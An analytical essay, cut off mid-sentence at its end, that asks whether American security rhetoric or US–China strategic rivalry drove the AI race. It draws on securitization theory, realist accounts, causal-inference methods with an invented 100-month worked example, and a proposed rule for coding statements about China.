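# Separating the effects of security rhetoric from US–China rivalry in the AI race

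## The two explanations of the AI race

Since about 2017, American politicians, technology executives and defence analysts have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China. Critics blame that description for secrecy around AI, rising military investment in it, and failed talks between the two governments about its dangers. Others reply that the United States and China were strategic rivals before anyone spoke of an AI race, and that the rivalry produced both the description and these outcomes.

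The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that such language may bring about the race it claims to describe. In their account, American leaders speed up because they believe they are racing, Chinese leaders read the speed as hostile intent and speed up too, and each round of spending then seems to prove that the race was real all along. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025), argues that the rivalry came first. It says the Chinese Communist Party already sees AI as a contest for control, which leaves the United States no option but to move fast. If that is right, the plan's language describes a race that already existed. The question was still open in November 2026, when Liu and Widder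 (2026) asked in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* how real the race was, in the week that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to continue their AI dialogue in Shenzhen.

Much of the policy response depends on which explanation is correct. If the rhetoric is the cause, changing it should help and would require few resources. Arbel and Tokson expect that once policymakers drop the race metaphor, they will be able to consider shared safety standards, slower development and agreements on military AI. If the rivalry is the cause, generals will keep budgeting against the other side's chips and models even if the president stops saying "race". Both may also contribute, with rivalry leading officials to speak of threats and their speeches then helping to secure the budgets. Softer language would do some good in that case, even though the problem began with the rivalry. A government that wrongly blames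 the rhetoric may neglect a real danger, while wrongly blaming the rivalry may lead it to tolerate a spiral it could have stopped.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitization theory is the main body of work on the effects of security rhetoric. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set it out in 1998 in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. On their account, someone has to make an issue into a matter of security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list the parts of this process. A speaker tells an audience that something of value (the "referent object", often the nation) faces a threat to its existence, that the matter is urgent, and that the danger justifies measures which ordinary politics would not allow. This is a "securitizing move". As Léonard and Kaunert summarise the original theory,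 the issue becomes a security issue once the audience accepts the move.

An advertisement from January 2025 fits the pattern fairly well. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, ran it as a full page in The Washington Post the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration, telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* places the letter among years of similar arguments from Wang and other executives, who presented China as an existential threat to American democracy. Wang is therefore the speaker, Trump the audience, American democracy the referent object, and the plan the source of the measures. It is harder to say whether Trump accepted the move. His Action Plan described a race six months later, but he had revoked President Biden's executive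 order on AI the day before the advertisement ran, so he may have needed no persuading.

Securitization theory does not address whether the threat is real, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make explicit. To say that someone has securitized an issue is to say that they persuaded people to see it as a threat. A researcher who finds securitizing speech about Chinese AI has therefore not shown that the speech exaggerates the threat, let alone that it caused anything.

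Not every mention of an AI race is securitizing rhetoric. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks), a review of 62 academic publications, distinguishes talk of an "AI race" or "AI competition" from talk of an "AI cold war" or "AI arms race". A race can be for market share, but talk of a cold war presents the other state as an external threat so large that it calls for exceptional measures. The plain race narrative claims only that the two countries are competing for a lead that one of them must win. It becomes securitizing rhetoric when the speaker adds a threat to survival and a demand for exceptional measures.

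Even rhetoric that treats AI as a security matter need not target China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. Some government texts named an adversary, pressed for urgent action and justified exceptional measures. Others, such as Biden's 2023 executive order, described diffuse future harms and called for precaution and regulation. The technical organisations mostly presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, a framing that securitization scholars call "macrosecuritization" and that supports cooperation between governments. Anyone who argues that security rhetoric wrecked cooperation therefore has to specify which kind of rhetoric they mean.

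### Rivalry and the security dilemma

Realists explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, so they can explain the AI race without referring to what leaders say about it. As He and Heeks describe the neorealist view, competition between Washington and Beijing is the inevitable result of a change in the balance of power. The popular version is Graham Allison's "Thucydides trap", the idea that when a rising power threatens to displace the dominant one, the strain makes war likely. Other scholars have found flaws in how Allison chose his historical cases, but politicians in Washington still like the idea.

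Rivalry here means what two states want, what they can do, and what they do to each other. The US–China rivalry is older than the security rhetoric about AI. He and Heeks date Washington's turn from engagement towards balancing against China to the Obama administration's "Pivot to Asia" of 2011, and they trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018. That sequence partly supports the realist explanation. But a rivalry over Taiwan and the South China Sea did not have to become a rivalry over language models, so the change still needs explaining.

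Realists usually explain a race like this by the security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself. Its rival can't be sure what the steps are for, feels less safe and responds in kind, and both end up less secure although neither meant to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to expect a severe dilemma with AI. AI capabilities, unlike numbers of planes and missiles, can't be measured with much precision, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. Some writers also believe that the first country to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues think that possibility alone could set off an intense dilemma. A milder version may already be under way. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls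 and China's escalating response as a snowball, in which each side reacts to the other.

Rhetoric can still matter in the realist explanation, because the security dilemma depends on beliefs about the other side's intentions and about how much there is to win, and leaders get some of those beliefs from speeches. This allows Arbel and Tokson to use the realist concept in arguing that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. A realist would attribute the dilemma to shifting power instead. Both explanations predict the same spiral of escalation, so observing one doesn't show which explanation is right.

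### Who holds which view

The best-known proponents of the view that the narrative came first are Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who have studied how the race narrative was promoted and by whom. The Transformer article, by one of the four, gives the reasoning. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person). (The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise, in cautious terms, to explore paths to general AI.) The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do say they aim to build AGI, has raised around $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into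 OpenAI. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) concludes that a race needs two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing AGI race is mostly among American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

That last step combines two causal claims. Race talk has supposedly already won defence contracts and held off regulation in the United States, but the claim that it will push China to race is a forecast, and so less secure. If the race is still a fiction, the talk has not yet had that effect. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* rightly makes this claim conditionally, saying that Chinese leaders also hear what American executives tell Washington and might come to accept the premise. Direct evidence of an effect on Chinese listeners is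 thin so far. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it is the right kind of evidence because it connects particular words to a Chinese audience.

Writers more often assume that security rhetoric only reports the rivalry than say so outright. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, comes close to saying it. He dates the new era of competition from two events of late 2022, the Biden administration's first export controls on semiconductors in October and the release of ChatGPT in November, and a new stage from the arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model in January 2025. In his account, policies and products drive this sequence, rather than speeches. Michael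 Horowitz, whom He and Heeks quote, had argued in 2018 that China and Russia were investing in AI to raise their relative military power and reshape the balance. Elected hawks talk the same way. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks worry that China is eroding America's lead. The comic-book vocabulary used on that occasion makes such officials weak support for the claim that the rhetoric adds nothing.

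The two accounts explain the export controls of October 2022 differently. Williams treats the controls as the start of the contest, while the Transformer account treats them as a result of the narrative. A national commission on AI had warned in 2021 that China's progress should worry all Americans, and a small circle of officials with links to that commission, a think tank and the White House science office did the key work on the controls. The two accounts can both be accurate about who did what. They differ on whether those officials would have restricted chips even without the narrative, given what China was doing, and descriptions of the officials' careers can't answer that.

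A third group accepts that the rivalry is real and holds that security rhetoric amplifies or redirects it. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre call the idea of a sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete" and count at least five separate races with China, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. He and Heeks found a small "critical-affirmatory" literature that criticises the narrative but accepts some of the security concerns as genuine. Rendall and colleagues, also in this group, take the fear of shifting power seriously as a cause of war, and they urge Washington not to provoke a race to superintelligence that China does not yet appear determined to run.

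American chip policy gives this group its best evidence. According to Transformer, key Biden officials came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage, so winning meant denying China advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. For David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, winning meant that the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that he cited the need to win the race in May 2025 when he defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The rivalry and the race talk both continued after Biden left office, so neither the existence of the rivalry nor the amount of race talk can explain the change in policy. A change in what people thought winning meant might explain it, but so might a change in which companies the president listened to,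 which Transformer also documents.

### Whether security speech causes policy or constitutes it

Even if someone showed that a speech led to a policy, securitization theorists would still disagree about whether to call the speech its cause. Their disagreement depends on a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin, which *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) places at the centre of the field. Austin used the term "illocutionary" for acts people perform *in* speaking. For example, a chair who says "the meeting is closed" thereby closes it. Perlocutionary effects are those people produce *by* speaking, such as frightening or persuading a listener, and a speaker may fail to produce them.

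Wæver treats securitization as the same kind of act as a chair declaring a meeting closed. In *The theory act* (2015), he takes from Austin the idea that language sets up shared situations and gives people roles and statuses in them, which is different from causally influencing their minds. Vuori (2015), in *Securitization Forum*, says that rights, responsibilities and authorisations change when an issue gains security status. For example, a president might validly declare that the design of advanced AI models is a national security matter, under a law that lets officials restrict anything with that status. Asking whether the declaration *caused* the officials' new authority is a little like asking whether the chair's words caused the meeting to be closed. Wæver also has a political motive. He wants speakers to be answerable for security speech, and nobody is answerable for it if context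 produces it.

Thierry Balzacq thinks this leaves out most of what matters. In his "sociological" version, securitization is a strategic practice whose success depends on the circumstances, what the audience is already disposed to believe, and how much power the speaker and listener each have. Context matters most, but it doesn't fully determine the result. Rivalry with China is therefore part of the theory, because it helps make an American audience ready to believe. Vuori, who sides with Wæver, answers that the illocutionary version also has a place for context, and that the two sorts of effect require different methods. A reader can find the illocutionary force of a speech in the speech itself, but not its perlocutionary effects.

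Guzzini (2011), in *Securitization as a causal mechanism*, argues that empirical work on securitization relies on causal mechanisms, whether or not researchers acknowledge it. According to his institute's summary of the article, a mechanism explains how something came about, and is more than a descriptive device but less than a general regularity. This doesn't require a law that security speech produces military budgets. Vuori takes from him two useful questions, what triggers securitization and what securitization triggers. Rivalry is a possible answer to the first, and secrecy, military investment and failed talks are possible answers to the second.

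Even when read as a causal theory, securitization theory is meant to explain less than some critics of the race narrative need it to. *‘Securitization’ revisited* says the theory aims to explain how a particular policy becomes *possible*, not why a government adopts it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, whose measures did not converge even though their rhetoric did. It finds that the theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda, but explains much less well what governments then do.

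Wæver's reading and the causal one explain different parts of the three disputed outcomes. A declaration can confer the power to keep secrets, so part of the secrecy may consist in the speech act rather than result from it. Military budgets and talks with Beijing depend on the later choices of other people, including people in China who never accepted the American claim, so only a causal argument can explain them. Vuori, who is critical of causal diagrams, cautions that securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for security policy, and any causal argument has to start from that point. A government can expand its military AI programme without a securitizing speech, and many such speeches lead to no policy.

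## Stating the causal question so that evidence can answer it

A testable claim that rhetoric caused the AI race names the speech, the speaker, some other speech to compare it with, the decision it affected, and the date by which the effect should have shown. "Rhetoric caused the race" is too loose to test because it doesn't specify whose words count, what the race consists of, or what would have happened without the words. Its defenders can therefore fit almost any event to it.

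*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) supplies some of these parts. It argues that American officials and companies use the arms race narrative to hold off regulation at home and to reduce international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This example includes a speech, a speaker and a kind of decision, but no alternative to compare the speech with and no date by which the decision would be made. A fuller claim might be that if Cruz and his allies had argued against regulation that year only on grounds of growth, without mentioning China, Congress would have been more likely to pass binding safety rules for AI developers by the end of 2026. This could easily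 be false. A senator who dislikes European regulation may oppose it whatever China does, in which case mentioning China changed his argument but had no effect on votes.

What the estimate measures depends on what a securitizing speech is compared with. If the alternative is silence, the estimate includes the effect of drawing attention to AI. If the alternative is a plain race narrative about market share, the estimate covers only the effect of the securitizing language. If the alternative is a warning that AI endangers everyone, the estimate mainly reflects the effect of blaming China. These comparisons could easily give different answers. For example, attention alone might raise a research budget, while talks with China might suffer only if the speech names it as an adversary.

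Political speech accumulates, so "the rhetoric" is a history of speeches. Blackwell and Glynn (2018) point out in *How to Make Causal Inferences with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data* that a cause which is either on or off in each period has 2^*t* possible histories after *t* periods. For 100 months that is about 10^30 histories, only one of which happened. Researchers therefore choose a few comparisons. They can estimate the effect of this month's speech on this month's decision, the effect of an earlier speech with later rhetoric held constant, or the effect of a lasting switch from weak rhetoric to strong. Blaming Cruz's announcement for a vote soon afterwards is a claim about a single speech. Arbel and Tokson's spiral is a claim about a lasting switch, which could be true even if no single speech had a detectable effect.

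### Five kinds of effect

Rhetoric can affect whether a measure happens, how large it is, when it comes, what form it takes, and whether it lasts. People usually argue about whether rhetoric caused a measure as if the answer had to be yes or no.

In May 2024, China announced a $47.5 billion fund for domestic semiconductors, which Grace Werner, in Palladium, lists among China's responses to American restrictions. She also notes that it was the third round of state-led investment in the industry within a decade. She dates the American labs' turn towards talk of great-power competition to the two years before she wrote, so that talk can hardly explain why China has chip funds at all, though it might explain this fund's size or timing.

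A claim that rhetoric caused a policy needs a date, because an effect on when a measure happens is easy to confuse with an effect on whether it happens. Suppose American officials would have restricted chip exports in October 2023 anyway, but security rhetoric about AI led them to do so in October 2022 instead. A researcher who asks whether controls existed by the end of 2022 would credit the rhetoric with the whole policy, while one who asks about the end of 2023 would find no effect.

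Rhetoric may influence the form of a measure more than its existence. Werner describes a Washington Post article in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented AI as a competition between nations and called for public-private partnerships to build AI infrastructure. Rivalry with China gives a government a reason to want computing power, but it doesn't explain why private companies should own it, because the government could also build and run its own computing centres.

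Chip exports also show why duration needs a separate question. Rendall and colleagues report that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. Even if race talk helped bring the controls about, it did not keep them at full strength.

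Realists can accept that speeches affect the timing or form of a major restriction without revising their theory much. But if speeches decided whether the restriction happened at all, while the two countries' power and interests stayed the same, that would seriously challenge realism.

### The causal graph

Researchers often draw a causal claim as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Here, one arrow runs from rivalry to rhetoric, because tense relations give speakers something to warn about, and another runs from rivalry to the outcomes (secrecy, military investment and failed talks). The disputed arrow runs from rhetoric to the outcomes. Rivalry is a confounder because it affects both, so rhetoric and the outcomes would rise and fall together even if rhetoric had no effect.

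Commercial interest also has arrows to both the rhetoric and the outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the argument that many promoters of the race narrative stand to gain from it, through investments, permissive regulation and other forms of influence. Companies that promote the narrative can also lobby for the same policies in private, so their interests could affect the outcomes even without public rhetoric about China. Rendall and colleagues compare their lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Werner thinks some executives sincerely believe AI is winner-take-all. That would not change the graph, because sincere executives also lobby.

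Technical surprises are another confounder. Werner attributes the change in the labs' message partly to how fast AI capabilities improved. A sudden advance gives executives something to talk about and defence ministries a reason to buy AI. ChatGPT's release is the obvious example. DeepSeek's model was also a technical surprise, but it belongs partly under rivalry because it changed American estimates of what China could do.

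The graph also needs to include what officials believe in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes an account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials, all of which came back to China, whatever the officials said in public. If beliefs like these drove policy, milder speeches would have changed little.

The remaining arrows run from outcomes and from rhetoric to *later* rivalry. The arrow from outcomes has fairly good support. Werner recounts that after the American chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. There is less support for the arrow from rhetoric, as Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold.

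These last arrows seem to make a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. Drawing each variable once for each period removes the loop. In such a graph, rivalry in 2022 affects rhetoric in 2023, which affects measures in 2024 and rivalry in 2025.

### What a self-fulfilling prophecy would require

Critics of the race narrative often call this feedback a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term in 1948, used it for a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Showing that the AI race fits this definition requires evidence that China was not racing when Americans first said it was, that Chinese leaders came to believe the American account, that they changed course because they believed it, and that this change produced the race. If China was already racing a little, American talk may still have made matters worse,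 but the belief was not false at first and so does not meet Merton's definition.

Werner, who uses the phrase, leaves open what the change of course would be. She reasons that if Chinese leaders accepted that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would either try to catch up or try to stop AI development altogether, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Anyone who would count both of these very different responses as confirmation should also specify in advance what Chinese conduct would count against the claim. Steady investment at the rate China had already planned would be a reasonable candidate.

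### An invented example of 100 months

Rivalry can make the effect of rhetoric look larger than it is. Suppose, in an invented example, that a researcher sorts 100 months by the level of US–China rivalry and by the strength of American security rhetoric about AI. For each month, she also records whether Washington adopted a restrictive measure, such as an export control.

| Rivalry | Rhetoric | Months | Months with a restrictive measure | Share |
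|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| High | Weak | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Low | Strong | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Low | Weak | 30 | 3 | 10% |

If she ignores rivalry, she finds a measure in 32 of the 60 months with strong rhetoric (53.3%) and in 8 of the 40 with weak rhetoric (20%), a gap of 33.3 percentage points. If she compares only months with the same level of rivalry, the gap is 10 points, both when rivalry is high (60% with strong rhetoric against 50% with weak) and when it is low (20% against 10%).

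The other 23.3 points come from rivalry. Rivalry was high in 83.3% of the months with strong rhetoric and in only 25% of those with weak rhetoric, a difference of 58.3 points. High rivalry also raised the chance of a measure by 40 points regardless of the rhetoric, and 40% of 58.3 is 23.3. In this invented example, rivalry produced most of the raw gap, but rhetoric still had an effect of its own.

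That effect rests on very few months. Rivalry was high while rhetoric was weak in only ten months. If there had been a measure in one more of those months, the share would have been 60%, and there would have been no gap under high rivalry.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Our researcher measured rivalry, but she did not measure lobbying or anything else in the graph. Sensitivity analysis is a way of asking how much such omissions could matter. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit on the damage that a hidden confounder can do. The limit depends on two ratios. One, *a*, is how many times more likely the confounder makes the outcome. The other, *b*, is how many times more common the confounder is when the supposed cause is present. At most, the confounder can have inflated the observed risk ratio by a factor of

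*B* = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this into a single number, the E-value. They set *a* and *b* equal and asked how large both would have to be to explain away the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the answer is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The raw risk ratio in the example is 53.3 divided by 20, or 2.67, which gives an E-value of about 4.8. A hidden confounder could therefore explain away the whole raw association if its risk ratios with strong rhetoric and with restrictive measures were both about 4.8, but weaker confounding could not. If one risk ratio were below 4.8, the other would have to be above it.

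Rivalry is not strong enough to explain the whole association. High rivalry is 3.3 times as common in months with strong rhetoric, and it makes a measure up to 5 times as likely. Those ratios give a *B* of about 2.3, so adjusting for rivalry can lower the risk ratio from 2.67 to no less than about 1.2. This agrees with the table, where some of the gap remains after the adjustment.

The E-value of 4.8 comes from an analysis that ignored rivalry. VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating the E-value after adjusting for the confounders the researcher measured. If rhetoric had been strong in all 100 months and the rates in the table had held, 44 months would have brought a measure (60% of the 60 high-rivalry months and 20% of the 40 low-rivalry ones). With weak rhetoric throughout, 34 would have. The adjusted risk ratio is 44 divided by 34, or 1.29, and its E-value is only 1.9. Corporate lobbying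 could quite plausibly be that strongly associated with both speeches and export policy. VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 7.2 for the link between formula feeding and infant deaths from respiratory infection, which they consider fairly robust. For a link between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, the E-value is 1.8, and they consider the evidence much weaker.

They also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. Even on the generous assumption that each month is an independent observation, the 95% interval for the adjusted ratio runs from about 0.7 to 2.4. It includes 1, so the second E-value is 1, the lowest possible. Chance could have produced the gap without any hidden confounder. One hundred months, more than eight years of data, is not enough to detect a 10-point effect with confidence.

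### When adjusting for rivalry is the mistake

A different causal process could produce the same numbers in the table. Suppose that speakers choose strong or weak rhetoric in the first week of each month, for reasons unrelated to China or chips. The researcher records rivalry in the second week, and any restrictive measure comes later in the month. In this case, strong rhetoric *raises* the share of high-rivalry months from 25% to 83.3%, and high rivalry then leads to restrictive measures.

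In this version, the real effect of the rhetoric is the full 33.3 points. Of these, 10 are direct and 23.3 come from the rhetoric raising rivalry, which is now a mediator. A researcher who adjusts for rivalry will get 10 points again and discard more than two-thirds of the effect. She can't detect this error from the table alone, so she has to know whether the rivalry came before or after the speeches.

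Adjustment can also introduce error. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that holding fixed a variable that the cause has affected can open misleading paths between cause and outcome. Suppose American speeches and Chinese technical breakthroughs can each increase rivalry. Among high-rivalry months, those with weak rhetoric will then more often have had a breakthrough, since something must have raised the rivalry. If breakthroughs also prompt export controls, those months will have extra controls, and the effect of rhetoric on controls will look smaller than it is.

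Rivalry probably both prompts speeches and responds to them. *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science* (Blackwell 2013) describes the resulting dilemma in election campaigns. Candidates adjust their advertising to the polls, so leaving the polls out of the analysis omits a confounder. But advertising also moves the polls, so controlling for them removes part of the advertising's effect.

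Blackwell's *Estimating dynamic treatment regimes*, an early poster on the same problem, gives some idea of how much this can matter. It used preliminary data from 68 races for senator and governor in 2000 and 2002. With the usual adjustment for changing conditions, an extra week of negative advertising appeared to raise the Democratic share of the vote by 0.37 points (standard error 0.21). The estimate was 0.87 with no adjustment for those conditions and 0.91 with a method designed for this kind of feedback (standard error 0.25 for both). Given those errors, the last two estimates do not meaningfully differ, but the usual adjustment gave less than half the effect of either.

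### Methods for a cause that keeps changing

Medical researchers have the same problem. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls it a "double bind". Severe depression makes a pregnant woman more likely to take antidepressants. The antidepressants then affect how depressed she is later in the pregnancy, which affects whether she keeps taking them. Biostatisticians have developed methods for such cases, and political scientists have borrowed them.

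One method weights each observation by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment it received, given what had happened before. In the original version of the invented example, weak rhetoric occurred in one in six high-rivalry months, so those months get a weight of 6. Strong rhetoric occurred in the other five in six, which get 1.2. When rivalry was low, strong rhetoric occurred in a quarter of months, which get a weight of 4, and the months with weak rhetoric get 1.33. After weighting, high rivalry makes up 60% of both the strong-rhetoric and the weak-rhetoric months. The chance of a measure is then 44% with strong rhetoric and 34% with weak rhetoric, a gap of 10 percentage points.

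With a single period, weighting gives the same answer as comparing months with equal rivalry. Weighting does better when rhetoric and rivalry keep affecting each other. In that case, the researcher estimates the probability of each month's rhetoric from *earlier* rivalry, speeches and measures, and multiplies these probabilities across the whole history. She does not hold later rivalry fixed, so her estimate includes any effect rhetoric has by changing later rivalry.

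Another method, sequential g-estimation, works backwards through time. Blackwell and Glynn explain it with the example of welfare spending and terrorism. To apply it to rhetoric, a researcher would first estimate the effect of the current month's speeches on the current month's measures, controlling for the rivalry that came before those speeches. She would then subtract that effect from the outcome. The remainder approximates the outcome if rhetoric had been weak this month. She can then estimate the effect of last month's speeches on this remainder, controlling only for what preceded them, and repeat the process for as many months back as she likes. At each step, she avoids controlling for anything that could have been caused by the speeches whose effect she is estimating.

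Both methods assume that the researcher has measured, for every month, everything that affects both that month's rhetoric and later policy measures. Statisticians call this "sequential ignorability". *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) notes that many social scientists find the assumption implausible. It is especially hard to believe for American AI policy, because intelligence assessments and much lobbying are secret. The paper extends weighting to unmeasured confounders that stay constant over time. That could help with geography, for example, but corporate lobbying on AI has changed considerably.

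Weighting requires some months when rivalry was high but rhetoric was weak. If Washington always talked tough when relations were bad, no weight could supply the missing comparison. Researchers also usually assume that one country's outcome doesn't depend on the treatment another country receives, which Blackwell and Glynn concede is questionable in much of international relations. If American speeches provoke Chinese spending, as the critics say, a study that treated the United States and China as separate cases would violate this assumption.

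The biggest difficulty is that there is only one US–China pair. Blackwell and Glynn's methods are for data on many countries. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) offers a model for cases with few treated units or even one. But as Blackwell and Glynn note, work with a single series typically has to extrapolate, assuming that the process behind the series stays the same. AI policy since 2017 has been far less stable than that. The methods are probably more useful here for deciding what to control for (things that came before the speech, and nothing that came after it) than for producing estimates.

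### The objection that rivalry is itself interpretation

All these methods assume that a researcher can find, or at least imagine, two months with the same rivalry but different rhetoric. Some scholars of international relations think this comparison makes little sense, because rivalry consists largely of how states interpret each other.

Alexander Wendt argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that states learn whom to fear from their dealings with one another, not from the distribution of power alone. His best-known illustration is that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than five hundred British ones. In the same way, a large new data centre in China adds to the rivalry and one in Japan does not, because of what Americans already believe about China. David Campbell went further in *Writing Security* (1992), arguing that danger is not an objective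 condition and that the United States has defined its identity by describing foreign dangers.

If they are right, a month with high rivalry and weak rhetoric may be one in which older rhetoric has worked so well that nobody needs to repeat it. Adjusting for rivalry would then mean adjusting for decades of accumulated speech. This would repeat the mediator mistake over a much longer period and make the effect of rhetoric look smaller than it is. The problem remains even if a researcher treats speeches as causes, so it does not depend on the dispute over whether security speech causes policy or constitutes it.

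Some parts of the rivalry do not change with this month's speeches, such as the number of warships near Taiwan, tariff rates and the output of Chinese chip factories. The objection is right that how Americans view the warships depends on interpretation, but an interpretation that formed over decades won't change much in the week after a speech. A researcher who compares decisions shortly before and after a speech, while the material indicators stay level, therefore holds most of the older interpretation fixed as well. Wendt's theory allows for this comparison, because it describes states forming their views of each other through gestures and responses that follow one another in time. Campbell would find the comparison less convincing, since he was not looking for causes.

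Short windows can show the effect of one more speech when Washington already distrusts Beijing, but they will miss slow effects, such as changes to a defence budget, which takes far longer than a week to prepare. They also can't show the effect of several decades of American talk about China, so no one should expect a figure for how much of the whole rivalry is material and how much is talk. A researcher can test a claim like the one about Cruz and the regulation of AI developers against the votes without such a figure.

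## Measuring the rhetoric and the rivalry separately

The invented example of 100 months assumed that the researcher had labelled every month correctly. In practice she would mislabel some, and the effect on her results depends on which label is wrong. Suppose she records the rhetoric perfectly but mislabels the level of rivalry in one month in five, at random. When she compares months with the same recorded rivalry, the gap between strong and weak rhetoric is about 27 percentage points, although the true gap is 10. Some of her "low-rivalry" months were actually tense ones, when strong rhetoric and restrictive measures were both common, so she attributes some of the rivalry's effect to the rhetoric. If she instead records the rivalry perfectly and mislabels the rhetoric at the same rate, the gap shrinks to about 4 points.

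Poor measurement biases the results toward the critics of the race narrative if it affects rivalry, and toward the realists if it affects rhetoric. Using the same material to measure both is also a mistake. If a researcher judges the level of rivalry from official speeches, she will end up comparing months with similar speeches and may find that rhetoric has little effect even if it has a large one.

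### A rule for coding statements about China

A coder can classify a statement by asking four questions. Does it describe the United States and China as competing over AI? Does it claim that one of them must win? Does it claim that losing would threaten the survival of something, such as the nation or democracy? Does it demand a measure that ordinary politics would not allow? If only the first answer is yes, the statement describes competition. If only the first two answers are yes, it is a plain race narrative. It counts as securitizing rhetoric only if all four answers are yes. Some statements contain a threat without an exceptional measure, or the reverse, and the coder should record those as partial cases rather than as securitizing rhetoric.

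Two statements show how the rule works. In a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is second and adds, "We want to make sure that we keep that lead." This describes competition, since wanting to stay ahead is weaker than having to win. In another clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," which is a race narrative. He doesn't say that anything's survival is at stake, and he doesn't ask for anything in that sentence. Under He and Heeks's distinction, the words "arms race" would put his statement in a more alarming category, but people use that phrase so loosely that it seems safer to require an explicitly stated threat.

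The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner provided one in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and, as Transformer reports, called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China. The answer to all four questions is yes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used a different method and also classified the essay as national securitization based on a threat.

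Burgum's statement might get a different code if the coder read his whole speech. According to Brookings, the Trump administration often cites the race as a reason for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. Before she starts, the researcher has to decide whether to code sentences or whole speeches, because longer texts will contain more threats and more demands.

Deciding which measures are exceptional is harder. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI, which is a threat on a grand scale, but he did so in an essay asking the government not to regulate AI. Conversely, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). That measure is plainly exceptional, but the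 coder would have to look for the threat elsewhere in the report. A workable test is whether the measure would suspend a rule or procedure that would otherwise apply, as secrecy orders and trade bans do. Ordinary deregulation would fail this test, and so would much of what technology companies ask for when they invoke China.

The rule will also miss threats that speakers only imply. *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that talk of an AI arms race draws on older Western fears of being overrun or controlled by China, and on the idea of a clash between civilisations. A listener who shares those fears may hear a threat to survival in a sentence that doesn't state one.

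Two people should code the same statements separately, and their raw rate of agreement can flatter them. Suppose each labels 40 of 200 statements as securitizing and they agree on 170, or 85%. Most of that agreement concerns statements that are obviously not securitizing. Two coders who picked their 40 at random would still agree on about 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

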